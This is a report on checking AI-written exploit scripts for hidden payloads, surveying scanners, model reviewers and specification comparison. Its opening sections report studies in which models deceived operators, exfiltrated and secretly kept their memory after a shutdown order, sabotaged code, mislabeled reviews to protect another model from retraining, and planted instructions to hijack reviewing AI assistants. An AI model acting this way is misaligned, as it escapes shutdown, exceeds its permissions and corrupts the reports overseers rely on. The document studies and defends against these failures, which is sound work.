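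Lynch and colleagues found similar behavior in other settings. Acting as a security agent, Gemini deployed unauthorized procedures and falsely named a manager as the approver. In a third scenario, it copied its memory files to a public site after an operator told it to shut down. When told to remove the copy, it made a secret one. In exploit terms, this combines exfiltration with something like persistence. These are individual transcripts, so they show what the model can do but not how often it does it.

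The main scenario's numbers also need cautious interpretation. The researchers searched for situations that would produce bad behavior and refined this one mostly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so other models might fail in versions that nobody tried. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. The scenario gave Gemini a moral objection to the work, a record of being overruled and broad access to the team's systems, whereas a request to read a lab server's hostname gives a model very little to object to.

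Weaker conflicts may have no effect. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, often sabotaged short programming tasks when its instructions were to serve American interests and an email then announced that the company was moving away from them. The sabotage was usually easy to see, because the code contained deliberate delays and sometimes comments calling it intentionally slow. But when the only cue was a company's name in the file's license notice, the share of tests the model's code passed had almost no correlation (0.03) with its preference for the company.

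### Whether reviewers notice planted code

Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) describes an early test of code review in which an attacking model tried to slip bugs past a defending model that reviewed its work. To win, the attacker had to plant several consequential bugs that stayed in the code for a simulated two weeks without looking suspicious enough to trigger further inspection. It won about 10% of the time against Claude 3 Opus and about 1% against the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

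Those models are long out of date, and attackers have improved along with reviewers, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The researchers told the attacker to plant bugs, so the game measured skill, not the inclination to plant them. A hidden payload would also be a different problem for a reviewer than a subtle bug, because the suspicious-looking code around it can disguise it.

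The same evaluation tested people, but on business decisions. Participants were given more material than they could absorb without an AI model's help, and some of the models secretly steered them toward the wrong answer. The most aggressive model caused more wrong decisions but also made people more suspicious. Many participants noticed the attempt or found it when they checked the model's work, while others accepted its advice without question. Anthropic thought apathy or too much trust might explain the mistakes as well as any skill in the model. A security tester with a working exploit and a deadline may be just as inclined to skip checking the code.

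In the real cases, the student in the AISI incident spotted the dropper, but the cryptocurrency user never questioned the scam address in the script. The student was judging a stranger's contribution, while the cryptocurrency user was working with code they had requested, as a tester would be. Two cases can't show that this difference mattered, but it would be worth testing in an experiment with human reviewers.

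A second model may also be unreliable as a reviewer. iTnews reports that the agent in the AISI incident had planted instructions meant to hijack AI coding assistants that might review its change. A reviewing model may also disagree with the purpose of the review. Lynch and colleagues asked models to report whether another model had obeyed its operator, and told them that a report of disobedience would lead to retraining that removed the other model's refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all 10 runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 7 of 10, while GPT-5.4 never did. When the researchers reversed the consequences, none of the three models mislabeled anything.

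A model reviewing the hostname script would have far less at stake. Still, it makes sense to choose one from a different company, give it the code and the specification, and not tell it what will happen if it finds something.

### From laboratory rates to a tester's request

These experiments measured attacks on outsiders during long, often impossible tasks, or interference with work that a model had reason to oppose. None involved requesting a short exploit from a model and then searching the delivered file for extra functions. Mythos 5's 82% is therefore not an estimate of the share of hostname scripts that would contain a hidden payload, which could easily be thousands of times smaller.

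Comparisons within an experiment should generalize better than absolute rates. Anthropic says it is most confident in results that compare conditions, because these depend less on how strictly an AI grader scores each answer. The findings about recent reminders and about removing a model's reasoning are comparisons of this kind, but nobody has repeated either with ordinary exploit requests.

The laboratory rates are more relevant to day-long agent jobs with a vague scope, where the model might also misjudge which systems are real. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that models doing actual work in its internal deployment traffic showed signs of believing they were in a simulation 0.76% of the time.

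Finding no payloads is weak evidence that a model never plants them, because the behavior may be rare. Opus 5.5 delivered no payload in 300 of AISI's runs. Even 300 independent runs could not rule out a true rate of about 1%, and these were less informative because they repeated 100 scenarios three times each. If 1 exploit in 10,000 contained a hidden payload, researchers would need about 30,000 independent requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A provider could generate that many short scripts, but someone would then need a reliable way to check them all.

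## Tests of static analysis: reading the code without running it

The easiest way to check a delivered exploit is static analysis, which means examining the code without running it. A person, a rule-based tool or another model can do this. No tool can predict the behavior of every program, but a hostname script is easy to analyze. Several static tools had good detection rates in tests from 2025 and 2026, but almost all of those tests used ordinary software packages. The one tool made for sorting exploits leaves most of the judgment to the tester.

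### From a folder of files to a list of actions

A thorough static analysis has five steps:

1. List every file in the delivery and every package the code would install, including the packages those packages require.
2. Decode any text in formats such as base64 and hexadecimal, and repeat until no encoded text remains.
3. Parse the code, which means turning it into a tree of statements and function calls.
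4. Find the sensitive calls, such as those that use the network, read or write files, start other programs, or touch passwords and keys.
5. Trace the data that reaches each sensitive call back to its source, and note the conditions under which the call runs.

OSSGadget, a Microsoft scanner, searches a package's text for suspicious words without parsing the code. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* that it raises many false alarms because it finds the names of download tools in instructions and comments.

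For the hostname job, the list should have one file, no packages, and one network call to the address the tester typed in.

A new scheduled task on the tester's machine would be easy to see in step 4, as a file write or a command. Code that reads the tester's SSH keys would also appear there, and step 5 would show whether the keys flow into a network call. An attack on the neighboring server would be harder to notice because it could use the same network call as the requested attack. Only the trace would show that the script also calculates a second address from the one the tester gave it.

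### SecurePoC

El Yadmani and colleagues created SecurePoC, the tool behind their 2.5% estimate, to help testers sort through exploits from GitHub. It looks for much the same indicators as their 2022 survey did (IP addresses, program files and encoded text), plus web addresses. It shows an analyst what it finds, along with any verdicts from VirusTotal and a similar database. It doesn't parse the code or trace data through it.

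The tool treats fixed public addresses as suspicious because the person who writes an exploit can't know which system a tester will attack. An AI-written exploit may contain the target's address because the tester included it in the request. Any other fixed address in the script would still need an explanation.

The researchers collected 20,423 distinct versions of exploit repositories. SecurePoC found at least one indicator in 5,874 of the 19,761 that could be processed. The other 662 were too large or took too long. Checking the indicators instead of all the code saved a lot of reading, since the median repository had 414 lines of code but only two indicators.

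An experienced security analyst then reviewed a random sample of 367 flagged repositories. The tool had extracted 2,387 indicators from them and identified 95% correctly. Its errors included mistaking software version numbers for IP addresses.

Deciding which indicators were malicious was much harder. VirusTotal flagged 281 of the 2,055 indicators (program files and web addresses) in the sample. Using strict criteria, the analyst judged 238 of those flags (85%) to be likely false alarms. Security tools and compiled exploits can set off antivirus scanners even when they contain no hidden payload. The other 43 flagged indicators came from 33 repositories, and the 2.5% estimate is extrapolated from those.

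To look for misses, the analyst read 100 repositories that SecurePoC had not flagged. None was malicious, although three contained encoded material that the tool should have found. However, finding no malicious repositories in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would mean about 400 missed among the nearly 14,000 unflagged repositories.

Datadog's researchers also ran SecurePoC on the 49 repositories from the MUT-1244 campaign. They give no detection rate, but they describe the results for three of the attacker's hiding places:

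- In the Python exploit, the tool found the encoded text and decoded it into readable commands.
- It flagged the file from which the fake exploit extracted its malware.
- In the 45,000-line setup file, it missed the malicious command but flagged some harmless encoded strings and showed the file's length, which the researchers thought would make any analyst suspicious.

The results leave out the campaign's fourth hiding place, the npm package.

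Analysts still had to judge every indicator themselves. Encoded text needed the most judgment, because they had no database to check it against. The databases would help even less with a one-off exploit from a model. SecurePoC also has no pattern for a new user account or a scheduled task, so it would flag nothing if the hostname script created either in plain text.

### Tools that list capabilities

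Some tools report what code can do and leave the reader to judge whether it is malicious. One of them, capa, comes from FLARE, a reverse-engineering team at the security company Mandiant. It examines compiled programs and shellcode, the raw machine instructions that some exploits inject into a target. It might report that a program can install a service or communicate over the web. Mandiant's *capa* page lists more than 890 built-in rules. Ballenthin explained in *capa*, presented at a 2023 conference, that experts write the rules to match function calls, pieces of text and oddities in the file, and that the tool shows the evidence for each match.

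Capslock, a Google tool, does something similar for Go source code. It follows chains of calls from a program through its packages until they reach a function that uses the network, accesses files or starts another program. It also marks places it cannot analyze, such as calls into code written in C. A tester could treat those marks as a reason to reject the program.

Neither tool reads Python, the most common identified language in El Yadmani and colleagues' collection. For a Python exploit, capa is still useful for any compiled files and for shellcode in the payload.

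A list of the code's capabilities is useful to a tester, who can check each item, such as "installs a service", against the request. On its own, though, the list is a poor way to judge whether the code is malicious. Guo and colleagues tested Packj, which in its static mode flags any package that uses a function from a list of 56 sensitive ones. It caught 98.7% of the malicious packages but also flagged 86% of the harmless ones.

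### Scanners for malicious packages

Scanners for package registries are meant to infer the purpose of code from what it can do. GuardDog, an open-source scanner from Datadog, combines 22 rules with a list of known harmless install scripts. Some of its rules trace data and raise an alarm only if sensitive information reaches a network call.

Guo and colleagues compared GuardDog with ten other detectors on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. *MalTotal* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer tool that finds sensitive calls, traces back from them and gives the relevant code to a language model. Two other papers report live trials on new PyPI uploads, but nobody knows how much malware the tools missed in those trials.

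| Tool | Test material | Malicious packages caught | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static mode | npm packages | 98.7% | 86% |
| GuardDog | npm packages | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| SocketAI (language model) | npm packages | 44.4% | 0.7% |
| IntelGuard (language model) | npm packages | 93.8% | 1.5% |
| MalTotal (language model) | Python packages | 96.9% | 4.3% |
| MalGuard | 64,348 PyPI uploads | Unknown | About 0.05% |
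| *One Detector Fits All* | 91,949 PyPI packages | Unknown | About 0.08% |

The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from the published counts. The last two rates are low enough for people to review every alarm. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a 37-day trial that produced about two false alarms and two or three real finds a day.

None of these tests reports a separate result for honest exploits. Guo and colleagues took their harmless samples from the most downloaded packages on npm. GuardDog may have had a slight advantage in their comparison, because the experts who checked the labels used it and OSSGadget to decide where to look.

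GuardDog's success also depends on how package malware usually starts. More than 90% of its detections come from two rules, one for commands that run during installation and one for suspicious web addresses. The hostname script has no installation step, so the first rule would have nothing to match.

Guo and colleagues also found that detectors do better when malicious actions form a recognizable chain. On average, the detectors caught 40% of packages that only collected data and 72% of those that only sent it out, but 85% of those that did both. A script that steals saved passwords would contain such a chain. The detectors would probably be worse at finding a script that adds a user account or attacks a second server, because its actions might not form one.

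Tools trained on old malware can also become outdated quickly. One machine-learning detector's results fell from 87% to 39% between 2021 and 2023. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to attackers writing shorter, plainer code that resembles harmless packages. A function that a model adds to an exploit could easily be short and plain too.

### Language models as reviewers

Guo and colleagues tested two language-model tools that differed greatly in how much malware they caught, although both used GPT-4.1 mini. SocketAI, which the researchers rebuilt from its published description, asks the model to challenge its own earlier findings, and the model often overturned correct ones. IntelGuard shows the model similar examples of known malware and asks whether the code fits the package's stated purpose. How a tester sets up a review may therefore matter as much as the choice of model. But IntelGuard's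 approach might work less well on exploits, because the requested attack would itself resemble known malware.

*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with various prompts and settings. The models rarely missed more than half of the malicious files, but in 51% of the configurations, more than half of their alarms were false. This part of the study used only 10 malicious and 93 harmless files, so the exact rates are uncertain.

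In a test more useful to exploit reviewers, the models had to identify what each malicious package did by choosing from 47 kinds of suspicious feature. Some of these correspond to the functions a tester would worry about.

| Kind of function | Closest feature in the test | Share of real cases found | Share of reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration | Data exfiltration | 35% | 82% |
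| Persistence | Change to a startup file | 28% | 4% |
| Callback | Reverse shell (gives an outsider a command line) | 70% | 31% |
| Broader targeting | None | Not tested | Not tested |

Some of the misses are only naming errors, since several of the 47 features overlap. When the researchers grouped all forms of exfiltration together, the models found 56% of cases. The models missed 77% of cases where malicious code waited for a particular condition, and 88% of cases where harmless-looking features disguised it.

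Most of the 13 models were small open-weight ones, and none is among the strongest available in December 2026. GPT-4.1 separated malicious files from harmless ones almost perfectly. Current models would probably score higher on both tasks, but a model may still recognize that a script is dangerous without identifying the function that matters. A tester already knows that an exploit is dangerous. Ryan and colleagues recommend using models to pick out packages for human review, which is sensible for exploits too.

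Zhao and colleagues warn that comments in the code could mislead a reviewing model into classifying malicious code as harmless. But removing the comments may also make the review less accurate. When the researchers gave the model only the lines connected to a sensitive call, it did worse than when given the whole function, and they suspect that the missing context, including comments, was the reason. A cautious tester could run the review twice, once with comments and once without, and investigate any difference.

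### Why exploits confuse scanners

El Yadmani and colleagues point out that conventional malware detection would flag every exploit, because opening a remote shell or gaining extra privileges looks malicious in any other program. Exploits can also contain long strings of unreadable bytes, such as shellcode or a deliberately malformed file. A scanner may flag these, sometimes correctly, as an attempt to hide something.

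*MalGuard* (2025) reports false alarms on even very simple code. Of the 144 packages that the tool flagged in its live trial, 31 were false alarms, and 25 of those were harmless test demos that made web requests or ran commands. A proof of concept that reads a hostname does both, so it could be flagged for the same reasons.

Zhao and colleagues scanned about 120,000 GitHub repositories chosen for their suspicious popularity. MalTotal flagged 1,553 of them. Reviewers confirmed 564 as malicious and rejected 502 as false alarms, many of them legitimate tools for controlling or monitoring computers. They set aside the other 487 because the projects described themselves as penetration testing, security research or malware collections. Excluding them was reasonable for a survey, but someone who hides malware in an exploit will describe the project the same way.

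Scanners therefore have the same problem as misuse classifiers, because a strict scanner flags the attack the tester requested and a tolerant one could miss an extra attack.

### Code that runs on the target

A static analysis tool may treat the payload in the hostname script only as text that the script sends to the lab server, and never analyze it as a program. The tester therefore has to extract the payload, decode it and analyze it separately, with a method that suits its language and the machine it will run on.

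In one of El Yadmani and colleagues' case studies, a Python exploit for BlueKeep, a flaw in Windows' remote desktop service, contained a long hexadecimal string that it sent to the target. Decoding the string revealed a command for PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool. That command contained more encoded text, which led to shellcode that downloaded and ran malware from an outside server. Someone who analyzed only the Python would have seen a script sending data to the target, as any exploit for this flaw would.

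The payload requested for the hostname job is a single readable command, which leaves little room to hide anything. For a more complicated job, the tester could ask for the payload as a separate file, in plain text where possible, with comments explaining any bytes that can't be made readable. The tester would still need to check those comments, but a separate file is much easier to analyze than text that the script assembles from pieces.

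Scanners are weak where code in one language runs code in another. MalTotal misjudged a package that used PowerShell to run a second file containing the malicious code. It also can't follow data from a Python script into a compiled library.

### What the delivered files may not show

Static analysis covers only the code the tester has. If a script downloads more code when it runs, the analysis can show the download and perhaps the address, but the code at that address may change afterward. The tester can reject any proof-of-concept script that downloads code.

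Packages cause a similar problem, as ChocoPoC showed, and MalTotal doesn't examine them. A tester who allows packages needs to pin their exact versions and analyze those versions too.

Some code is present but unreadable. El Yadmani and colleagues found Python exploits encrypted with a tool called PyArmor. SecurePoC flagged the encrypted text, but the analysts couldn't tell what it did. Running the exploits also revealed little, because the servers they contacted had gone offline. A tester working with a model can at least ask it for a readable version.

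Filler hides a function among readable code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that attackers with suspected links to Russia used against Ukrainian organizations. Both contained large amounts of AI-generated decoy code. LONGSTREAM checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times, apparently to make the script look like a routine administrative tool. In CANFAIL, the model had left comments marking certain blocks as unused. Google thinks the attackers probably asked for the filler, so these cases are not evidence that models add it unprompted.

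Filler probably hinders people and reviewing models more than it affects data tracing, because a trace skips code that never reaches a sensitive call. In a pilot study, Zhao and colleagues gave a model 250 malicious projects in different forms. A quarter of the whole projects were too long for the model to process, and it missed 4.1% of the rest. It missed 0.5% when given short extracts that the researchers had prepared by hand. Preparing those extracts required knowing where the malicious code was, so an automatic tool would do worse.

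Models also pad code that has no hidden payload. Google found a criminal group's exploit that it believes a model helped to write, and the script was full of tutorial-style explanations, a detailed help menu and an invented severity score. Length and unnecessary comments are therefore weak evidence of a hidden payload, but they give the tester more to read.

### Reading the whole script

Unlike most software, a proof of concept is often short enough for a person to read in full. A quarter of the exploit repositories that El Yadmani and colleagues measured had 107 lines of code or fewer, and half had no more than 414. Professionals also already review exploits in bulk. According to VulnCheck's *Death by 20k PoCs* (2026), the company's team reviewed and curated roughly 20,000 public exploits in 2025.

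A script's length is only a rough guide to how hard it is to review, because one line can hold thousands of encoded characters and a ten-line script can install a very large package. Testers can make review easier by asking for a single file with no packages, no downloaded code, and no encoded text outside the payload. For the hostname job, the tester should then be able to account for every sensitive call within minutes. If the model responds that the exploit can't work under those limits, the tester can ask which limit is the problem and spend the extra review time there.

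## Tests of specification comparison: checking the code against the request

A static analysis tool can report that a script opens a network connection, but not whether the tester wanted one. Specification comparison adds that information. The tester lists what the exploit may do and what the delivered code does, then looks for anything that appears only on the second list. Researchers have had fairly good results with similar comparisons on phone apps and on add-ons for AI agents. Nobody appears to have published a test of the method on AI-written exploits.

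### Turning a request into a specification

The request for the hostname job is only a sentence or two long, so it omits many details. To write a specification, the tester splits the request into questions that a reviewer can answer from the code, and marks each possible answer as required, permitted or forbidden.

| Field | Required | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts and ports | The lab server, port 443 | None | All others |
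| Files read | None | Python's own files | All others on the tester's machine |
| Files written | None | None | All, on either machine |
| Processes started | The hostname command on the lab server | None | All others, on either machine |
| Packages | None | Python's standard library | Anything that needs installing |
| Data returned | The hostname, on the tester's screen | An error message | Any other data, any other recipient |
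| Duration and clean-up | Exit after one attempt | Up to 30 seconds | Anything that keeps running or stays behind |

Anything the tester did not list counts as forbidden. If the tester listed forbidden functions instead, they would have to think of every harmful one in advance, and a hidden payload may well do something nobody thought of.

The entries also need to be specific. An entry such as "may use the network" would permit an attack on the neighboring server, and "may run commands on the lab server" would permit the code to create a new user account. Entries that name the address, port and command rule out both.

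The required column guards against a script that fakes its result. For example, a script that printed an invented hostname without contacting the lab server would do nothing forbidden. *Automated Exploit and Security Test Generation* (Bui, Iannone and colleagues, 2026), a review of 67 studies, points out that exploits often lack an automatic check of success because a person usually looks at the result. For the hostname job, the tester can ask the server's owner for the real name and compare it with the script's output.

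### Metasploit's partial specification

Exploit writers already record some of this information. Metasploit is a widely used framework of ready-made exploits and related tools, which its developers call modules. Metasploit's *Definition of module reliability side effects and stability* requires every new module to include notes on three subjects:

- Stability: whether the module might crash the service or the whole operating system, and whether the target would recover by itself.
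- Side effects: whether it leaves files on the target, changes its configuration, shows up in its logs or locks accounts. There are even values for noises and for physical effects such as heat.
- Reliability: whether it works every time, may fail on the first attempt, or has to wait for an event such as a restart before the payload runs.

These notes would cover some of the "files written" and "clean-up" rows for the hostname job. They have no field for the addresses a module contacts, the data it takes or its effects on the tester's own machine, so a module that uploaded the tester's saved passwords could still have completely accurate notes.

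The module's author writes the notes, so someone still has to check them. For targets that reviewers can't easily obtain, Metasploit also asks contributors for a packet capture, a recording of the network traffic that shows the exploit working. A capture would show at least some of the destinations that the notes leave out.

Rapid7 (2012), the company behind Metasploit, ranked exploits partly by whether they reliably identify the target system before attacking it. A tester on a crowded network could add this check to the specification as a requirement, so that the script stops if the machine at the address is not the expected one.

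### A worked comparison

Suppose a model delivers a hostname script with a short summary, and the tester's analysis finds eight behaviors. The example is invented.

| Behavior | Specification | Model's summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends one web request to the lab server | Required | Mentions it | Match |
| Runs the hostname command there | Required | Mentions it | Match |
| Prints the reply | Required | Mentions it | Match |
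| Asks the local name server for the lab server's address | Forbidden (another host) | Silent | Implied by the task |
| Makes the lab server's web software log the request | Forbidden (writes a file) | Silent | Implied by the task |
| Saves the reply to results.txt | Forbidden | Mentions it | Disclosed extra |
| Tries the next address if the lab server does not answer | Forbidden | Silent | Hidden payload |
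| Creates a scheduled task on the lab server | Forbidden | "Handles housekeeping" | Hidden payload |

Subtraction removes the first three rows and leaves five. For each of these, the tester can ask whether the exploit would work without it. If the tester gave the server's name instead of its numerical address, the script has to look up the address. The log entry is also unavoidable because the lab server writes one for every visitor. The lookup and the log entry both belong in the permitted column of the next specification.

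The tester, not the model, should answer that question. Mythos 5 rationalized treating a real developer as part of an exercise, and a model could just as easily rationalize treating a neighboring server as part of the job. The tester can check by removing the behavior and seeing whether the script still returns the hostname.

The results file is harmless and the model mentioned it, but the specification still forbids it. Disclosure lets the tester object to the file but does not authorize it. The tester can amend the specification to allow the file or ask for a version without it.

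The summary omits the second address and describes the scheduled task so vaguely that no reader would learn about it. Both of these last two rows count as hidden payloads. The label does not imply a motive, since the second address could be a clumsy attempt to be helpful.

### Evidence from phone apps

*Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions* (Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues, 2014) describes CHABADA, an early system of this kind that checked Android apps against their descriptions in Google's app store. CHABADA sorted 22,521 apps into 32 groups by the topics of their descriptions. It then listed the sensitive functions in each app's code, such as reading the user's location, and flagged apps whose functions were unusual for their group.

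One of these was a guide to London restaurants, which was placed in the navigation and travel group. It used the internet and the phone's location like the other apps in that group, but it also collected the phone number, the device's identifier and the user's accounts, and sent them to an advertising service that the description never mentioned.

The researchers inspected the five strangest apps in each group, 160 in total. They judged 26% to be malicious and another 13% dubious. In a separate test with 172 known malicious apps, CHABADA flagged 56% of them, along with 16% of the ordinary apps. When the researchers put all the apps in one group, it caught only 24% of the malicious ones, so grouping apps by what they were supposed to do had more than doubled detection. *Mining Android Apps for Anomalous Behaviors* (Gorla, January 2015) later reported a detection rate above 70%.

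CHABADA had no specification for any app, so it inferred one from similar apps. This can go wrong if those apps misbehave. For example, it flagged two poker games because they did *not* collect sensitive data, unlike most of their group. A version for exploits would have a worse comparison group. Many public exploits open a remote shell, so it would probably treat a shell as normal even for a tester who asked only for a hostname.

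### Evidence from agent skills and tools

Recent studies examine agent skills, packages of instructions and code that give an AI agent a new ability. Users and agents rely on the author's description and rarely read the code, much as a tester might rely on a model's summary.

*Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillScope, a tool that extracts the security-relevant actions from a skill's code and traces how data moves between them. A language model then compares the results with the skill's description. Two people independently reviewed all 4,556 skills in the study without seeing the tool's verdicts, which makes this the most thorough of the tests. SkillScope found 96.5% of the skills with undisclosed behavior, and 84.8% of its alarms were correct.

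The reviewers found undisclosed behavior in 9.4% of the skills. In about half of the cases that SkillScope caught, the code used a password or key that the description had not mentioned and sent it to an outside service. In another 24.3% of skills, the code was merely more detailed than the description. For example, a description might promise a summary report without naming the output file.

The rate is very different if every omission counts. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) applied the same kind of subtraction to 49,943 skills. It compared each skill's declared and actual capabilities, using a set of 29, and found at least one difference in 80.0% of the skills. That count includes declared capabilities that were never used. A classifier attributed 81.1% of the differences to oversight and 18.9% to hostile intent, though nobody has checked those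 labels by hand. A tester should expect most mismatches to be innocent, and their number to depend heavily on how much detail the specification demands.

Wu and colleagues also tested their method as a malware detector. It caught 92.8% of 404 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 2.2% of 502 harmless ones. But most of the malicious skills were synthetic attacks they had generated. The method caught only 64% of the 44 real ones, though that was twice as many as the same language model caught when it read the skills without the extracted evidence.

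*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines tools that AI models use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. About one tool in ten did not match its description. One was described as converting PDFs locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Another was described as asking the user before each trade but placed trades without asking.

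DCIChecker found 97.5% of the mismatches in a test on real tools, but that figure is probably too high. The researchers sampled equal numbers of flagged and cleared tools, although the checker clears almost nine in ten. Five of the 200 cleared tools in the sample had mismatches. At that rate, the checker would have missed about 380 among all 15,123 tools it cleared, and its detection rate would be nearer 83%. This estimate is rough because it is based on only five misses.

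*SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the last of these tools, which looks for mismatches in both directions, including features that a skill promises but lacks. The tool identified 89.0% of the skills with a mismatch, but only 58.1% of the individual mismatches.

The table puts the results side by side. Some of the rates come from recalculating published counts.

| Study | What counted as a problem | Problems found | Other items flagged |
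|---|---|---|---|
| Gorla and colleagues | Known malware among phone apps | 56% | 16% |
| He and colleagues | Undisclosed security-relevant behavior in skills | 96.5% | 1.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | Malicious skills | 92.8% | 2.2% |
| Shi and colleagues | Any mismatch in an agent tool | About 83% | About 0.5% |
| Meng and colleagues | Any mismatch in a skill | 89.0% | 13.7% |

These rates do not transfer easily, even from one collection of skills to another. SkillScope had a 96.5% detection rate in one paper, but when Meng and colleagues ran an adapted version on their own benchmark, it found only 8.3% of the mismatched skills in the smaller part (133 skills) and 0.8% in the larger part (500 skills). The comparison is somewhat unfair, because SkillScope looks for undeclared behavior, which accounted for only 41 of the benchmark's 442 mismatches.

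### What carries over to exploits

The harmless items in these studies were ordinary apps, skills and tools. Exploits might be easier to check in one respect. A malware scanner flags the requested attack, whereas a comparison would exclude it along with everything else the tester permitted. The short list that remains could be quick to review.

But a coarse comparison would miss a hidden payload that uses the same capability as the requested attack. Wu and colleagues' tool records that data goes to the network, but not where. *SkillProbe* (2026), another skill auditor, describes a capability only by the type of resource and the level of access. Either tool would probably describe an attack on the lab server and an attack on a neighboring machine in the same way, so a checker for exploits has to compare actual addresses and commands.

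Some details of the designs are useful to anyone who wants to use a model for the comparison:

- He and colleagues found that SkillScope's detection rate fell from 94.7% to 79.0% on a sample of 300 skills when the model received raw code instead of the extracted list of actions. Without a fixed set of categories, the share of correct alarms fell from 87.8% to 72.3%. Both results favor listing the actions first and comparing them field by field.
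- Wording matters a great deal. When Shi and colleagues asked a model whether the code was consistent with the description, it found 47% of the mismatches. When they asked whether the two were *inconsistent*, it found all of them but raised more false alarms. DCIChecker asks both questions and uses a third prompt to settle disagreements.
- A reviewing model should not be able to overrule the subtraction. In one case from Wu and colleagues, the model judged a skill safe although it hid a reverse shell in encoded text. A fixed rule overrode that verdict.

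### Vague requests and unlisted functions

Comparing code against a request cannot show that the code exceeds a limit the request never set. If the tester asks a model to "check whether the lab server is vulnerable", a script that tries five different attacks arguably does what the request says. DCIChecker also performed worst on vague wording. In a set of artificial mismatches, it recognized 26 of the 40 overly vague descriptions, and at least 38 of 40 in every other category.

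Requests also change during a conversation. *SecureForge* (2026), a paper on preventing flaws in model-written code, includes sensible rules for reconstructing what a user finally asked for. A proposal becomes part of the task if the user replies "go ahead", but not if the user ignores it. A later instruction replaces any earlier one it conflicts with. Under these rules, the specification would exclude a target list that the model suggested and the tester never acknowledged.

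The opposite problem occurs when the task needs a function that nobody listed. For example, the web application on the lab server may start a shell to run the hostname command, which would violate the "processes started" row of the table. Such omissions commonly cause false alarms. Of SkillScope's 74 false alarms, 35 concerned details of file handling or stored settings that the description already covered in general terms.

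No single document is likely to mention everything the code needs to do. *Piecing together app behavior multiple artifacts case study* compared 16 sources of information, such as descriptions and permission requests, for each of 14 popular apps and found every source incomplete by itself. Testers could keep a shared list of functions that exploits of a given type normally need, and add to it after each job. Each addition applies to every later script, so the entries should be narrow. An entry such as "look up the target's name" is safe to reuse, but "use the network as needed" would make most of the specification useless as a check.

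The comparison also can't flag a behavior that is missing from its list of what the code does, so code with an undisclosed function can appear to match the request. SkillScope missed 15 skills with undisclosed behavior, and in 14 of those cases its search rules did not detect the relevant code.

### When the model writes the specification

Writing a specification is tedious, so a tester may ask the model to do it. If the same model then writes the exploit, it can add a function the tester didn't request and write a specification that permits it. If the specification included a line such as "may contact adjacent hosts for fallback", the seventh row of the worked comparison would count as a match instead of a hidden payload. This could happen without deception, because a model that misread the scope would probably make the same mistake in both the specification and the code.

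Letting the model check its own work has a similar flaw. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) argues that checks that don't rely on an agent's own output reduce self-confirming claims of success, but the tester must then trust the checker.

The best remedy is for the tester to write the specification before seeing any code. Its seven short rows take a few minutes to write, and most can be reused across jobs. The tester can also give them to the model with the request, since explicit limits reduced overreach in earlier experiments. A model could still help by pointing out gaps, as long as the tester approves every change.

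A second person, or a model from a different company, can also write a specification from the same request without seeing the first. If one specification allows a name lookup and the other does not, the request was ambiguous, and the tester can decide whether to allow the lookup before any code arrives.

The tester can also give one specification for the exploit to two companies' models and compare what the two scripts do. Their code may look different, but both should contact the same host and run the same command. An action that appears in only one script deserves attention. This method resembles diverse double-compiling, the countermeasure to Thompson's compiler attack, although two correct exploits need not behave identically. The comparison would also miss any function that both models had learned from the same public text, and it doubles the analysis.

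### Restricted formats

One restricted exploit format is the template used by Nuclei, an open-source vulnerability scanner. A template is a text file that lists what requests to send and what to look for in the response. A template for the hostname job could contain one request and one pattern that extracts the name from the response. A template limited to web requests has no instruction for reading the tester's SSH keys.

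Nuclei also supports templates that run code on the tester's machine, and it can use an outside server to detect callbacks from the target. The tester would need to leave both features off, and a reviewer still has to read the payload inside the request.

For flaws that crash a program, the model could deliver only the input that causes the crash. The tester then feeds it to the program with a trusted tool, so no model-written script runs on the tester's machine. But a crash proves less than a working exploit, and it would not meet the requirements of the hostname job. The input may also contain machine instructions that run on the target, and these unreadable bytes are harder to review than a script.

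A reduced version of Python is a middle option between a template and an unrestricted script. *SeqMaestro* (2026) describes a biology tool that runs code written by a language model. Before running anything, it blocks imports from outside a short list and functions that open files or build new code from text. It then gives the code only a minimal set of built-in functions. Finally, it compiles the same parsed version that it inspected, so the checked code and the running code can't differ. The paper warns that a determined adversary could still get around these measures unless the process is isolated.

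A hostname script needs network access, which such a list would normally exclude. The tester could supply a small function that sends requests only to the lab server. The model would then write only the code that builds the request and reads the reply, and that code would not need to import a network library.

A program can check the packages row even for an ordinary script. *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compares the packages that code imports with the project's declared list, then searches the public registry for any not on the list. This separates invented names from real packages that nobody declared. For the hostname job, the declared list would be empty.

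A more ambitious approach would replace the review with a proof. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes ways to produce a machine-checkable proof that a skill stays within its declared capabilities. Its companion paper had called that level of assurance "aspirational". Such a proof would be much easier to produce for a one-request template than for a free-form exploit.

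### Attributing a function to the tester or the model

When an exploit does damage, the tester, the client and the AI company may disagree about who wanted the function that caused it. The request, the code and the model's description of the code are relevant evidence.

A tester who requested a function is responsible for its presence in the code, even if the description leaves it out. A function that neither the request nor the description mentions is a hidden payload unless the task implied it. A description can also include something that the code doesn't do, which was the most common kind of mismatch Shi and colleagues found.

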